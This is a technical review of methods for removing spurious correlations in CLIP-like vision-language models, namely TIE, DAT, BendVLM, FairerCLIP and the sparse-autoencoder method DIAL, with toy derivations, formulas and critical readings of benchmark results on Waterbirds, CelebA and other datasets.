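### The algorithm

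TIE has three steps:

1. Embed one prompt for each attribute value, such as "a photo with a water background", and scale it to length 1. The result is $v_a$.
2. Average the inner product $\langle h,v_a\rangle$ over images with that attribute value. The result is the scale $\lambda_a$.
3. Subtract $\lambda_a v_a$ from each image with that value, then classify it with the ordinary class prompts.

TIE uses the true label of each image's spurious attribute, including for the image it is classifying. A variant called TIE* instead uses pseudo-labels that CLIP predicts from the attribute prompts, both to estimate the scale of the shift and to shift the image embedding.

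The published algorithm defines the scale as an expectation but does not specify which images to average over. According to Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, TIE's public code uses the training split of the target dataset. In *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026) also note that both variants need additional data for the scale, although neither trains any parameters.

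The choice of split can matter because the Waterbirds training images are skewed. Suppose that the land prompt also encodes landbirds and has the embedding (−0.6, −0.8). Its inner product is 1 with a landbird on land but 0.28 with a waterbird on land. If the two birds are equally common, the scale is 0.64, and TIE shifts the waterbird's score to +0.36 and the landbird's to −0.36, so both are classified correctly. If 95% of the land images show landbirds, the scale is 0.96. The waterbird then scores +0.68, but the landbird scores −0.04, so a little noise would cause it to be misclassified.

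In theory, TIE should compute a separate average for each class and then weight the classes equally, but this would require class labels. Lu and colleagues justify the simpler average with a t-test on Waterbirds, which compared the inner products of the two classes on the same background. The p-values were 0.78 for ViT-B/32 and 0.40 for ViT-L/14, and they conclude that the means are equal, but a high p-value shows only that the test found no clear difference. Their second check is more convincing because they measured worst-group accuracy at different scales and found that the estimated scale was close to the best one for both backbones.

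### What a wrong label does

In the toy example, let the water and land prompts have the embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1), and let the scale be 0.8. The waterbird on land starts at (0.6, −0.8). With the correct label, "land", TIE subtracts 0.8 × (0, −1) and moves the image to (0.6, 0). The score for "waterbird" rises from −0.28 to +0.36, and the image is classified correctly.

With the wrong label, the method subtracts 0.8 × (0, 1) and moves the image to (0.6, −1.6). The score falls to 0.36 − 1.28 = −0.92, a larger error than before. A waterbird on water with the wrong label moves to (0.6, 1.6) and scores +1.64, so it is still classified correctly. In this example, wrong labels cause errors only when the bird and background don't match, which are the images the method is meant to help. The average accuracy of the pseudo-labels can therefore be misleading, because pseudo-labels that are usually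 right but wrong for waterbirds on land would be of little use.

Wrong pseudo-labels can also cause TIE* to misclassify images that plain CLIP classifies correctly. For example, plain CLIP gives a "waterbird" score of +0.28 to a waterbird image with only a hint of land in the background, at (0.6, −0.1). Suppose the water prompt also encodes a little of the bird, at (0.28, 0.96), and the land prompt is its opposite. The image then matches the water prompt better, so TIE* labels it "water" and moves it to about (0.38, −0.87). Its score drops to −0.47, and it is misclassified.

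Something similar seems to have happened on Waterbirds. With ViT-L/14, TIE's worst-group accuracy was 78.82%, so it scored at least that on both landbird groups. TIE*'s worst-group accuracy was 61.60%, and its worst group must have been landbirds. That percentage matches 1,389 correct answers out of 2,255, the size of each landbird group, but no whole number of correct answers out of 642, the size of each waterbird group. Replacing true labels with pseudo-labels thus lowered accuracy on one landbird group by at least 17 percentage points. The toy example suggests that the affected images were landbirds on water that CLIP had labelled "land". Plain CLIP probably did better on that group, since its average accuracy implies at least 77% on each landbird group if every test image has equal weight.

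Lu and colleagues also attribute most of TIE*'s failures to wrong pseudo-labels, and found that worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly as the pseudo-labels became more accurate. They suggest better prompts or a small set of images labeled with their spurious attribute as remedies.

Better prompts can help a good deal, but the gain is hard to predict. With ViT-L/14, the worst-group accuracy of TIE* on Waterbirds ranged from 45.90% to 65.26% depending on the wording:

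| Words for the background | "A photo with …" | "A photo with a spurious feature, …" | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: fluid, ground | 53.97% | 46.48% | 45.90% |
| Plain: water, land | 61.60% | 63.77% | 60.62% |
| Specific: sea, lake, farmland, desert and others | 65.26% | 63.19% | 59.56% |

Lu and colleagues advise naming the feature, or more specific kinds of it, after a short introductory phrase. Averaging five phrases from GPT-4 for each background raised worst-group accuracy by about four points with ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 but made no real difference with ViT-L/14.

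### Translation compared with projection

Lu and colleagues argue that projection, as in RoboShot, distorts the distribution of the embeddings, whereas translation preserves it. Subtracting a constant vector moves a group's mean and leaves its covariance unchanged, while projection also removes all variation along the chosen direction. This is an advantage if the direction encodes only the background, because one lake or forest differs from another and a constant shift leaves those differences in the score as noise. But if the direction also encodes the bird, projection deletes information about the bird that a shift would keep.

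Their comparison uses the Gaussian model with unit variances. Writing the background coordinate first and the bird coordinate second, let the class prompts define the direction $(1,\beta)$ and the spurious prompts the direction $(1,\alpha)$. A spurious direction with $\alpha=0$ is exact. The formulas that Lu and colleagues print contain slips. With an exact direction, for example, RoboShot's accuracy still depends on $\beta$, although projection has left only the bird coordinate and its weight can't affect the answer. Working from the definitions, with equally common groups and $0\le\alpha<\beta\le1$, the worst-group accuracies are

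$$\text{projection: }\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}\right),\qquad \text{translation: }\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}\left[\beta-\frac{\alpha(\beta-\alpha)}{1+\alpha^2}\right]\right).$$

The table shows the results for $\beta=0.75$, the ratio in the toy example. The angle is the error in the spurious direction. At 40 degrees, $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, so the last row comes from the same model but not from these two formulas.

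| Error in the direction | Projection | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| 10° | 79.1% | 69.9% |
| 20° | 72.5% | 69.2% |
| 30° | 64.3% | 70.5% |
| 40° | 7.9% | 71.4% |

In this example, projection does better than translation up to an error of about 24 degrees, so the direction need not be as exact as Lu and colleagues suggest when they write that RoboShot does better only as $\alpha$ approaches 0. Their main point still holds, because projection fails badly when the error is large, and it reverses most answers beyond the limit of about 37 degrees already found for RoboShot. Translation is hardly affected, because a shift along such an inaccurate direction can still put the threshold in the right place.

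This advantage depends on which way the direction is wrong. Lu and colleagues consider only positive $\alpha$, where the water prompt leans towards waterbirds. If it leaned 20 degrees towards landbirds instead, projection would still score 72.5%, but translation would score only 62.3%. A lean towards waterbirds is more likely if the text encoder has learned to associate water with waterbirds, so the positive case is probably more relevant.

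To test the comparison on real images, Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for six words for land backgrounds, such as "desert" and "hill", and six for water, such as "pond" and "river". Using one word for each background gives 36 combinations, and using two gives 225, since each background has 15 possible pairs. TIE clearly outperformed RoboShot in both tests, and its results depended less on the wording. But TIE was also given the true background of every image and RoboShot wasn't, so the tests don't isolate the effect of translation.

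Another experiment suggests that much of this stability comes from the true labels. Across three prompt templates on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.63% to 71.35% for TIE, from 44.35% to 54.41% for RoboShot, and from 56.14% to 67.60% for TIE*. Translation without the true labels (TIE*) was about as sensitive to the template as projection (RoboShot), presumably because the prompts then determine the labels as well as the direction.

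### Results on the five benchmarks

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, as Lu and colleagues report them.

| Benchmark | Model | Plain prompts | RoboShot | TIE | TIE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 31.93% / 83.72% | 45.17% / 64.43% | 78.82% / 84.12% | 61.60% / 78.98% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 41.37% / 68.48% | 54.41% / 71.92% | 71.35% / 79.82% | 61.24% / 76.91% |
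| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 35.36% / 80.64% | 26.61% / 69.06% | 52.96% / 83.62% | 34.11% / 81.19% |
| Waterbirds | ALIGN | 47.50% / 69.83% | 41.02% / 50.95% | 56.07% / 69.54% | 52.49% / 64.27% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 73.35% / 81.20% | 82.61% / 85.54% | 84.60% / 86.17% | 81.98% / 84.27% |
| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 78.89% / 84.27% | 80.52% / 84.77% | 82.63% / 85.11% | 82.61% / 85.10% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 69.69% / 81.58% | 73.96% / 80.90% | 75.32% / 81.71% | 75.30% / 81.70% |
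| ISIC | BiomedCLIP | 42.21% / 70.21% | 53.30% / 59.84% | 65.87% / 69.90% | 61.11% / 71.68% |
| COVID-19 | BiomedCLIP | 44.83% / 61.81% | 32.75% / 53.10% | 52.17% / 62.50% | 50.22% / 61.08% |
| FMoW | ViT-L/14 | 18.06% / 26.02% | 10.88% / 19.79% | 20.19% / 26.62% | 19.84% / 26.65% |

TIE raised worst-group accuracy in all ten cases, and in eight of them its worst-group accuracy was the highest of any method tested. Its average accuracy never fell by more than 0.31 points. TIE* raised worst-group accuracy in nine cases. These results are more consistent than those of the prompt-editing methods, each of which lowered worst-group accuracy in at least one case. But the gains vary widely. The 7-point gain on COVID-19 is smaller than the standard error, which is about ten points for groups of the likely size, and the gain on FMoW is only about 2 points. On CelebA, CLIP apparently recognises sex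 well enough that the pseudo-labels work nearly as well as the true ones.

TIE trailed another method only twice, both times with ResNet-50. PerceptionCLIP did better on CelebA, and Orth-Cali did better on Waterbirds, where TIE* did worse than plain prompts. TIE's Waterbirds score of 52.96% corresponds to 340 of 642 waterbirds classified correctly. If the average weights every test image equally, accuracy on landbirds was at least 85%, so the classifier still labeled too many birds "landbird" on one of the backgrounds. A larger shift for those images would have classified more waterbirds correctly but fewer landbirds. Lu and colleagues suspect a mismatch between text and image directions, which could make the shift too small. A general preference for "landbird", which their model assumes is absent, would have the same effect.

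The size of the shift also depends on small differences between prompts, so a slight change in wording could alter it considerably. Chuang and colleagues found that water prompts were only 0.04 closer to "waterbird" than to "landbird", while land prompts were 0.10 closer to "landbird". With a scale of about 0.2, a typical similarity between an image and a matching text, TIE would lower the lead of "waterbird" over "landbird" by about 0.01 on water backgrounds and raise it by 0.02 on land backgrounds.

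Lu and colleagues describe another kind of failure, in which something other than the listed attribute dominates the picture. One Waterbirds photograph has a prominent watermark. With the prompt "a photo with a water background", their heat map stayed on the watermark, but with "a photo with a watermark" it moved to the bird. TIE can therefore correct only for attributes that someone has listed. The heat map is weak evidence, as are similar ones for other Waterbirds and ISIC images, because subtracting a constant vector doesn't change how a class score responds to the pixels. A gradient-based heat map can change only through some additional step, such as rescaling the embedding after the shift.

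## Comparing each image with a set of reference images

TIE shifts all images with the same background by the same vector and takes the direction of the shift from a text prompt. The prompt may not accurately indicate where real photographs lie in the embedding space, but a user with example images can measure their positions directly. Density-Aware Translation (DAT), which Hasanebrahimi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares each new image with labelled examples from every group. BendVLM uses example images to correct the prompts, and FairerCLIP uses them to learn new embeddings.

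### Common and rare images

*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024), by Levi and Gilboa, examines CLIP's embeddings before CLIP scales them to length 1. The image and text embeddings form separate ellipsoids, neither centred on the origin. Common concepts lie closer to the mean embedding than rare ones do. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use this to argue that an unusual image, such as a waterbird on land, lies in a sparse outer region, where a class prompt may match it less well than it matches a landbird on water.

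They support this by noting that images of waterbirds on land are rare in the Waterbirds dataset. But we can't tell from the benchmark whether such images are also rare in the web data used to train CLIP.

### How DAT scores an image

DAT keeps a reference set of $n$ image embeddings for each group, with $y$ for the class and $a$ for the attribute value. It chooses them by herding, which adds one image at a time so that the average of the chosen images stays as close as possible to the group's mean embedding $\mu_{y,a}$. The $m$-th choice is

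$$p_m=\arg\min_{z}\Bigl\|\mu_{y,a}-\frac1m\Bigl(z+\sum_{j<m}p_j\Bigr)\Bigr\| .$$

For a new image with embedding $h$, DAT then measures how isolated the image would be within each group. It uses the simplified local outlier factor,

$$D_{y,a}(h)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(h)}\frac{d_k(h)}{d_k(o)},$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_k(h)$ contains the $k$ nearest reference images and $d_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest. The value is about 1 if the image is as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs, and larger if it is isolated. Because it is a ratio, images in a widely scattered group are not penalised for the scatter.

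DAT divides the similarity between the image and each group prompt by this value raised to the power $\lambda$:

$$\tilde s_{y,a}=\frac{\langle h,w_{y,a}\rangle}{(D_{y,a}(h)+\varepsilon)^{\lambda}} .$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose an image of a waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of a landbird in land" and 0.25 to "a photo of a waterbird in land", so group prompts alone misclassify it. If its outlier scores are 1.10 among landbirds on land and 1.02 among waterbirds on land, with $\lambda=10$ the two similarities become 0.10 and 0.21, and DAT correctly classifies the image as a waterbird.

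DAT also computes an average for each class, using its $M$ group scores and the unchanged score of the plain class prompt:

$$\tilde s_{y,\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{M+1}\Bigl(\sum_a\tilde s_{y,a}+\langle h,w_y\rangle\Bigr).$$

The method picks the class with the highest value among all the group scores and averages. A class's average can exceed its group scores only if the plain prompt's score is higher than all of them, so the plain prompt matters most for images that look isolated in every group. On Waterbirds, using only the group scores or only the averages beat the baselines, but neither consistently matched using both.

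With $\lambda=10$, the reference images affect the result far more than the text does. If two prompts have similarities of 0.25 and 0.24, a 0.4% difference in the outlier scores is enough to reverse their order. DAT then behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an image to the group whose labelled examples it most resembles. As one would expect, changing the wording had little effect, and averaging five descriptions of each background changed DAT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by at most 0.31 points. Running the method on outlier scores alone would show how much the text still contributes.

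### What the reference sets contain

| Benchmark | Images per group | Taken from | $k$ | $\lambda$ for DAT | $\lambda$ for DAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | training split | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| CelebA | 128 | validation split | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| COVID-19 | 40 | training split | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| FMoW | 50 | training split | 30 | 10 | 10 |

DAT needs the class label and the spurious label of every reference image. It needs neither label for the test image, because it compares that image with all the groups. TIE does need the test image's spurious label.

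The Waterbirds training split contains exactly 56 waterbirds on land, so that group's reference set is the whole group, and herding selects images only for the other three. The four reference sets total 224 images, but herding also needs each group's mean, so DAT as tested used both labels for all 4,795 training images. A user could label 56 images per group and skip herding, though the results might differ.

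For FMoW, the notation implies a reference set for each class in each region, or up to 310 sets and 15,500 images in total. If a group has too few images, DAT treats its outlier score as infinite, which reduces the group's score to zero. This probably happens to many classes in Africa and Oceania, which have far fewer training images than the other regions.

DAT*, a variant of DAT, replaces the spurious labels with pseudo-labels that CLIP predicts from the attribute prompts. It still needs the class labels. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues write a reference embedding as $z_{y,a}$ for DAT and $z_{y,\hat a}$ for DAT*, where the hat marks a predicted label, and they give no procedure for predicting $y$. Their appendix says that DAT* doesn't require "target-domain supervision", which is hard to reconcile with using class labels from the target dataset's training split. TIE* uses no class labels,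 so the two methods receive different information even if both are called zero-shot.

Wrong pseudo-labels could seriously affect the smallest group. The Waterbirds training split has about 1,060 waterbirds on water. If CLIP mistook 5% of their backgrounds for land, about 53 of these images would be grouped with the 56 real waterbirds on land, and nearly half the candidates for that reference set would be wrong. Deliberately assigning up to 15% of DAT's reference images to the wrong group changed worst-group accuracy by no more than three points, but that error rate is much lower than the one in this example.

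### The link to Bayes-optimal scoring

If all groups are equally common, the best possible rule for identifying an image's group is to pick the one with the highest probability density $p_{y,a}(h)$ at that image. This is the Bayes-optimal rule. To relate DAT to it, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues analyse the margin

$$m_{y,a}(h)=\tau\langle h,w_{y,a}\rangle-\lambda\log D_{y,a}(h),$$

where $\tau$ is a positive constant. They assume that the outlier score tracks density, with constants $\alpha>0$ and $\eta$ and an error $e_{y,a}$ never larger than $c$ in absolute value:

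$$\log D_{y,a}(h)=-\alpha\log p_{y,a}(h)+\eta+e_{y,a}(h).$$

Substituting this into the margin gives the theorem:

$$m_{y,a}(h)=\tau\langle h,w_{y,a}\rangle+\alpha\lambda\log p_{y,a}(h)-\lambda\eta-\lambda e_{y,a}(h).$$

DAT thus adds a log-density to the text similarity. When comparing two groups $g$ and $g'$, the constant $\eta$ cancels, so DAT certainly agrees with the Bayes-optimal rule if

$$\alpha\lambda\,|\log p_g-\log p_{g'}|>\tau\,|\langle h,w_g-w_{g'}\rangle|+2\lambda c .$$

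The reference images also show how common an image is, which cosine similarity alone can miss. In an elliptical cloud of embeddings, two images can be at the same angle from the centre even though one lies along the long axis, where images are common, and the other along the short axis, where they are rare.

The theorem relies heavily on this assumption, which is doubtful. Doubling every distance in a group would leave the outlier scores unchanged but lower the density, by an enormous factor in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The bound $c$ may therefore have to be so large that the guarantee covers few images. The theorem also differs from the method because it treats the logarithm of DAT's score as $\tau\langle h,w_{y,a}\rangle$, when it is actually $\log\langle h,w_{y,a}\rangle$, and omits the averaged scores.

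In one published plot for ViT-L/14, images of waterbirds on land had higher outlier scores among their own group's references than among the references for landbirds on water. DAT divides by the outlier score, so this should favour the wrong group. For landbirds on water and for dark-haired men in CelebA, the scores were in the order the method requires. DAT still classified at least 83% of waterbirds on land correctly with ViT-L/14, so the plot may be mislabelled, or other parts of DAT's rule may determine how these images are classified.

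### Results of DAT and DAT*

The last two columns give worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. The others give worst-group accuracy only.

| Benchmark | Model | Plain prompts | TIE | DAT | DAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 31.93% | 78.82% | 83.33% / 89.57% | 79.75% / 87.87% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 41.37% | 71.35% | 75.08% / 80.36% | 64.02% / 82.33% |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 35.36% | 52.96% | 75.08% / 83.83% | 63.71% / 82.65% |
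| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 73.35% | 84.60% | 84.94% / 86.54% | 84.93% / 86.54% |
| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 78.89% | 82.63% | 78.53% / 87.09% | 78.53% / 87.11% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 69.69% | 75.32% | 80.79% / 87.09% | 78.53% / 88.29% |
| COVID-19 | BiomedCLIP | 44.83% | 52.17% | 65.22% / 75.69% | 72.41% / 74.30% |
| FMoW | ViT-L/14 | 18.06% | 20.19% | 27.75% / 31.19% | 18.63% / 29.56% |

DAT has a higher worst-group accuracy than TIE in seven of the eight rows. The largest difference is on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, where text and image directions may differ and measuring the images directly should help most. The best earlier method in that row was Orth-Cali. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues list its score as 60.84%, but Lu and colleagues reported 64.80%, which reduces DAT's lead from about 14 points to about 10.

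On CelebA with ViT-B/32, DAT scored slightly below plain prompts, but the difference is negligible. Several of the published CelebA scores are consistent with a worst group of 177 images (78.53% is 139 of 177), which implies a standard error of about three percentage points. DAT's score with ViT-L/14 appears elsewhere in the paper as 85.35%, which fits the published gap better.

DAT* loses most where CLIP predicts the attribute poorly. On FMoW it barely improves on plain prompts, presumably because CLIP can't reliably predict the region from a satellite image. Its lead over DAT on COVID-19 could come from as few as two X-rays. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, better descriptions of the backgrounds raised DAT* from 64.02% to 74.68%, almost the level of DAT, but average accuracy fell from 82.33% to 78.82%.

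Two simpler alternatives suggest where the gains come from. Replacing the outlier score with the plain distance to the tenth-nearest reference image gave 71.49% on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, about the same as TIE. Mean-centring, which corrects for the different centres of the image and text embeddings and needs no labels, raised the worst-group accuracy of group prompts from 10.44% to 66.51% with ViT-L/14. Much of the group prompts' failure on this backbone therefore seems to come from a global offset rather than the local densities that DAT was designed to correct.

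### BendVLM: making a prompt equally similar to both sexes

Gerych and colleagues showed that a prompt can be orthogonal to the text directions for sex and still be closer to images of men than to images of women. Their method, BendVLM, uses reference images to correct this. It handles each prompt separately when the user submits it, so the user doesn't have to choose the classes in advance.

In the first step, a language model (Mistral-7B) rewrites a prompt such as "a picture of a nurse" to mention a male and a female nurse. BendVLM projects out the resulting directions, together with general directions for sex, and obtains $z'$. In the second step, it takes the 100 reference images of each sex that are most similar to $z'$ and computes their mean embeddings $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. It then finds the closest unit vector to $z'$ that has the same average similarity to both sets. The published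 solution simplifies to

$$z^*\propto z'-\frac{\langle\mu_1-\mu_2,\,z'\rangle}{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

This method also uses orthogonal projection, but it takes the direction from images. It can therefore fix the toy case in which a land background also lowered an image's bird coordinate by 0.7. The waterbird on land was at (−0.1, −0.8), and the projected prompt (0.6, 0) misclassified it. The waterbird on water is at (0.6, 0.8), so the two images differ by (0.7, 1.6). Removing that direction changes the prompt to about (0.50, −0.22), and both waterbirds score +0.13. The landbird prompt becomes the exact opposite of the waterbird prompt, so both waterbirds are classified correctly.

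BendVLM needs the attribute label of each reference image but not its class label, because it uses the 100 nearest images in place of images labeled with the class. This could fail when a combination of class and attribute is rare. In the Waterbirds training split, at least 44 of the 100 land images chosen for "waterbird" would be landbirds, so the difference between the means would partly encode the type of bird. The published tests used only photographs of people.

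The table shows results for hair-colour prompts on CelebA with ViT-L/14. Skew is the image-search measure from the Orth-Proj tests. It is 0 when the search results have the same mix of men and women as the dataset. AUC is the probability that a person with the requested hair colour scores higher than a person of the same sex without it, and the table gives the lower of the values for men and women.

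| Method | Skew | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 0.118 | 0.761 |
| Orth-Proj | 0.146 | 0.807 |
| Orth-Cali | 0.067 | 0.803 |
| BendVLM, first step only | 0.102 | 0.796 |
| BendVLM, second step only | 0.021 | 0.754 |
| BendVLM | 0.011 | 0.802 |
| BendVLM, references from FairFace | 0.036 | 0.791 |

The reference images almost eliminate the skew but do little for AUC. But AUC is a poor test of the second step because it depends only on the order of scores within one sex, so it isn't affected by any difference in level between the sexes. Worst-group accuracy would reflect such a difference, but Gerych and colleagues don't report it.

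*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes BendVLM as using additional information from the downstream task. This fits BendVLM's main experiments, which use half of each dataset as reference images and the other half as test images. The FairFace result suggests that reference images from another dataset also work, though less well.

Correcting for sex with the full method raised the racial skew of search results on FairFace from 0.606 to 0.837. With the second step alone, the skew was 0.594. The text projection seems to be responsible for the increase, since Orth-Proj and Orth-Cali also raised the skew.

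### FairerCLIP: learning new embeddings

Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, use a whole training set to learn one map for image embeddings and another for text embeddings. Each output of a map is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples,

$$f(h)=\sum_i\theta_i\,k(h_i,h),$$

where the kernel $k(h_i,h)$ is large when $h$ is close to example $i$. Unlike projection, such a map can be nonlinear. Let $Z_I$ and $Z_T$ be the new image and text embeddings, $Y$ the class and $S$ the spurious attribute. FairerCLIP maximises

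$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,S)+\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,S)+\tau_z\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T).$$

$\mathrm{Dep}$ measures statistical dependence, including nonlinear dependence, and is zero when two variables are independent. The objective rewards embeddings that predict the class, penalises those that reveal the attribute and keeps images and texts aligned. When one map is fixed, the best choice for the other solves an eigenvalue problem, so training alternates between the two maps. Training took 32 seconds on Waterbirds.

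The new embeddings have one dimension fewer than the number of classes. For two classes, each embedding is a single number, so the cosine similarity between an image and a text is either 1 or −1. FairerCLIP therefore assigns an image to the class whose text embedding has the same sign as the image's, which makes it a nonlinear two-class classifier.

When there are no class labels for training, FairerCLIP uses CLIP's predictions instead and updates them after each round. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, updating the predictions raised worst-group accuracy from 81.1% to 86.1%. FairerCLIP also uses CLIP's predictions of the spurious attribute, but keeps them fixed because the new embeddings contain less and less information about that attribute. Only the training is done without labels, since Dehdashtian and colleagues chose the settings on validation images with true group labels.

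| Benchmark | Backbone | Plain prompts | Orth-Cali | FairerCLIP, no training labels | FairerCLIP, class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 45.3% | 68.8% | 78.1% | 86.0% |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 39.6% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 76.1% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 82.2% | 80.4% | 81.5% |

Without training labels, FairerCLIP's worst-group accuracy is 9 to 10 points higher than Orth-Cali's with ViT-L/14 but about the same with ResNet-50. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute the weaker ResNet-50 results to the embeddings. On Waterbirds, they found that ResNet-50's embeddings depend less on the type of bird and more on the background than ViT-L/14's do.

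A later test, in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), was less favourable to FairerCLIP. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, the method reduced the largest disparity between demographic groups from 30.0 to 21.4 points, but the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, fell from 60.7 to 56.6. RoboShot achieved the same reduction with an F1 score of 55.8 and no training images.

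FairerCLIP also needs enough examples of the rare groups. With a random 5% of the Waterbirds training images, or about 240 images with only about three waterbirds on land, its worst-group accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 87.7% for the full set. DAT reached 83.3% with 224 reference images, 56 of them waterbirds on land. The methods differ in other ways, but these results suggest that balancing the examples across groups may matter more than having many of them.

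## Editing image features without labels

DAT and BendVLM use labelled reference images to work out how the spurious attribute affects the embeddings. Labels might not be needed if a tool could split each embedding into parts that each represent one thing, such as a forest, a lake or a beak. DIAL (Disentangle, Identify, And Label-free removal) uses a sparse autoencoder to do this (Yalavarthi et al., ICLR 2026). SegDebias instead outlines the bird in the photograph and alters everything around it.

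### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of some of them. For an image embedding $h$ it computes

$$z=\mathrm{act}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions $f_1,\dots,f_l$, and the activation $z_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is present in the image. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most activations at zero. In the toy example, an ideal dictionary would contain "waterbird" (1, 0), "landbird" (−1, 0), "water" (0, 1) and "land" (0, −1). The waterbird on land would be 0.6 times "waterbird" plus 0.8 times "land".

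DIAL uses the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025). Older designs either penalise large activations, which makes all activations too small, or keep the same number of features for every image, however complex. The Matryoshka design reconstructs the embedding several times during training, from the $k_1$ most active features, then the $k_2$ most active, and so on, and minimises a weighted sum of the errors. DIAL puts the most weight on the reconstructions from few features.

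Each autoencoder has eight features per embedding coordinate, or 6,144 for ViT-L/14. The autoencoders for ordinary photographs were trained on CC3M, which contains about three million captioned web images. The one for medical images was trained on PMC-15M, the same 15 million figures and captions used to train BiomedCLIP.

The learned features are less sparse and harder to name than those in the toy dictionary. With this design and ViT-L/14, Zaigrajew and colleagues found that 83% of activations were zero on average, so about 1,050 of the 6,144 features were active, more than the embedding's 768 coordinates. The team could confidently match only 140 of the 6,144 features to a named concept.

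### Finding the background features

DIAL takes an attribute list and a batch of unlabelled images. For each attribute value $a$, such as "land background", it uses CLIP to divide the images into a set $P_a$ that seems to show the attribute and a set $N_a$ that doesn't. It then gives every feature an attribution score:

$$S(f_j,a)=\left(\frac{1}{|P_a|}\sum_{i\in P_a}z_{i,j}-\frac{1}{|N_a|}\sum_{i\in N_a}z_{i,j}\right)\cos(f_j,t_a),$$

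where $z_{i,j}$ is the activation of feature $j$ for image $i$ and $t_a$ is the embedding of the attribute prompt. A feature scores high if it is more active on land images and also points in the direction of the land prompt.

In the toy example, "land" scores 0.8 because its average activation is 0.8 on land images and 0 on water images, and it matches the land prompt exactly. "Landbird" scores 0 because it is perpendicular to the land prompt. Its score stays 0 even if most land images show landbirds, although the difference in activation alone would then wrongly pick it out.

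DIAL ranks the features by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the smallest number that together account for at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total. With absolute scores of 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, setting $\alpha=0.75$ keeps one feature and $\alpha=0.85$ keeps two. Yalavarthi and colleagues prefer this rule to keeping a fixed number of features because a simple concept such as a coloured patch may need only a few, while a land background may need many. The rule also gave better results in their tests.

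### Removing part of the subspace

DIAL combines the features for all the attribute values and discards those least aligned with their average direction. With the columns of $Q$ as an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by the rest, the edited embedding is

$$\hat h_{\text{clean}}=\hat h-\lambda\,QQ^\top\hat h .$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary orthogonal projection, and smaller values remove only part of the component. In the toy example, the waterbird on land moves from (0.6, −0.8) to (0.6, −0.8(1−λ)). Its "waterbird" score is 0.36 − 0.64(1−λ), which is positive when λ > 0.4375.

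The published procedure also multiplies each feature by a weight before computing $Q$. Rescaling vectors doesn't change the space they span, so the weights matter only for deciding which features to discard.

Removing many features at once can also damage the class information. In a space of 768 dimensions, the span of 200 independent features would contain about a quarter of the squared length of a randomly chosen direction. Yalavarthi and colleagues argue that the features are nearly orthogonal, citing average cosine similarities of about 0.0015, but positive and negative values cancel in such an average, and 6,144 directions can't all be orthogonal in 768 dimensions. They report $\alpha$ for each dataset but not how many features it selects, so the size of any damage is unknown.

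### Selecting the images to edit

To limit the damage, DIAL edits only images that seem to be affected by a spurious attribute. It treats CLIP's class predictions as pseudo-labels and computes a centre for each class $c$,

$$\mu_c=(1-\omega)\,m_c+\omega\,w_c ,$$

where $m_c$ is the mean embedding of the images predicted to be in class $c$, $w_c$ is the class prompt and $\omega$ is a weight. DIAL flags an image if the closest centre belongs to a class other than the predicted one, or if the image's nearest neighbours point to another class.

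At $\omega=1$, the centres are the prompts themselves. CLIP predicts the class of the closest prompt, so the centre test can never flag anything. Yalavarthi and colleagues used this setting for CelebA and FMoW, so only the neighbours mattered there. They used $\omega=0$ for the other three benchmarks.

Neither test can detect errors that are entirely consistent. In the toy example, CLIP predicts "landbird" for every bird on land. If the groups are equally common, the centre for "landbird" is (0, −0.8), which is the closest centre to the waterbird on land. That image's neighbours are other waterbirds on land with the same wrong prediction, so DIAL doesn't flag it.

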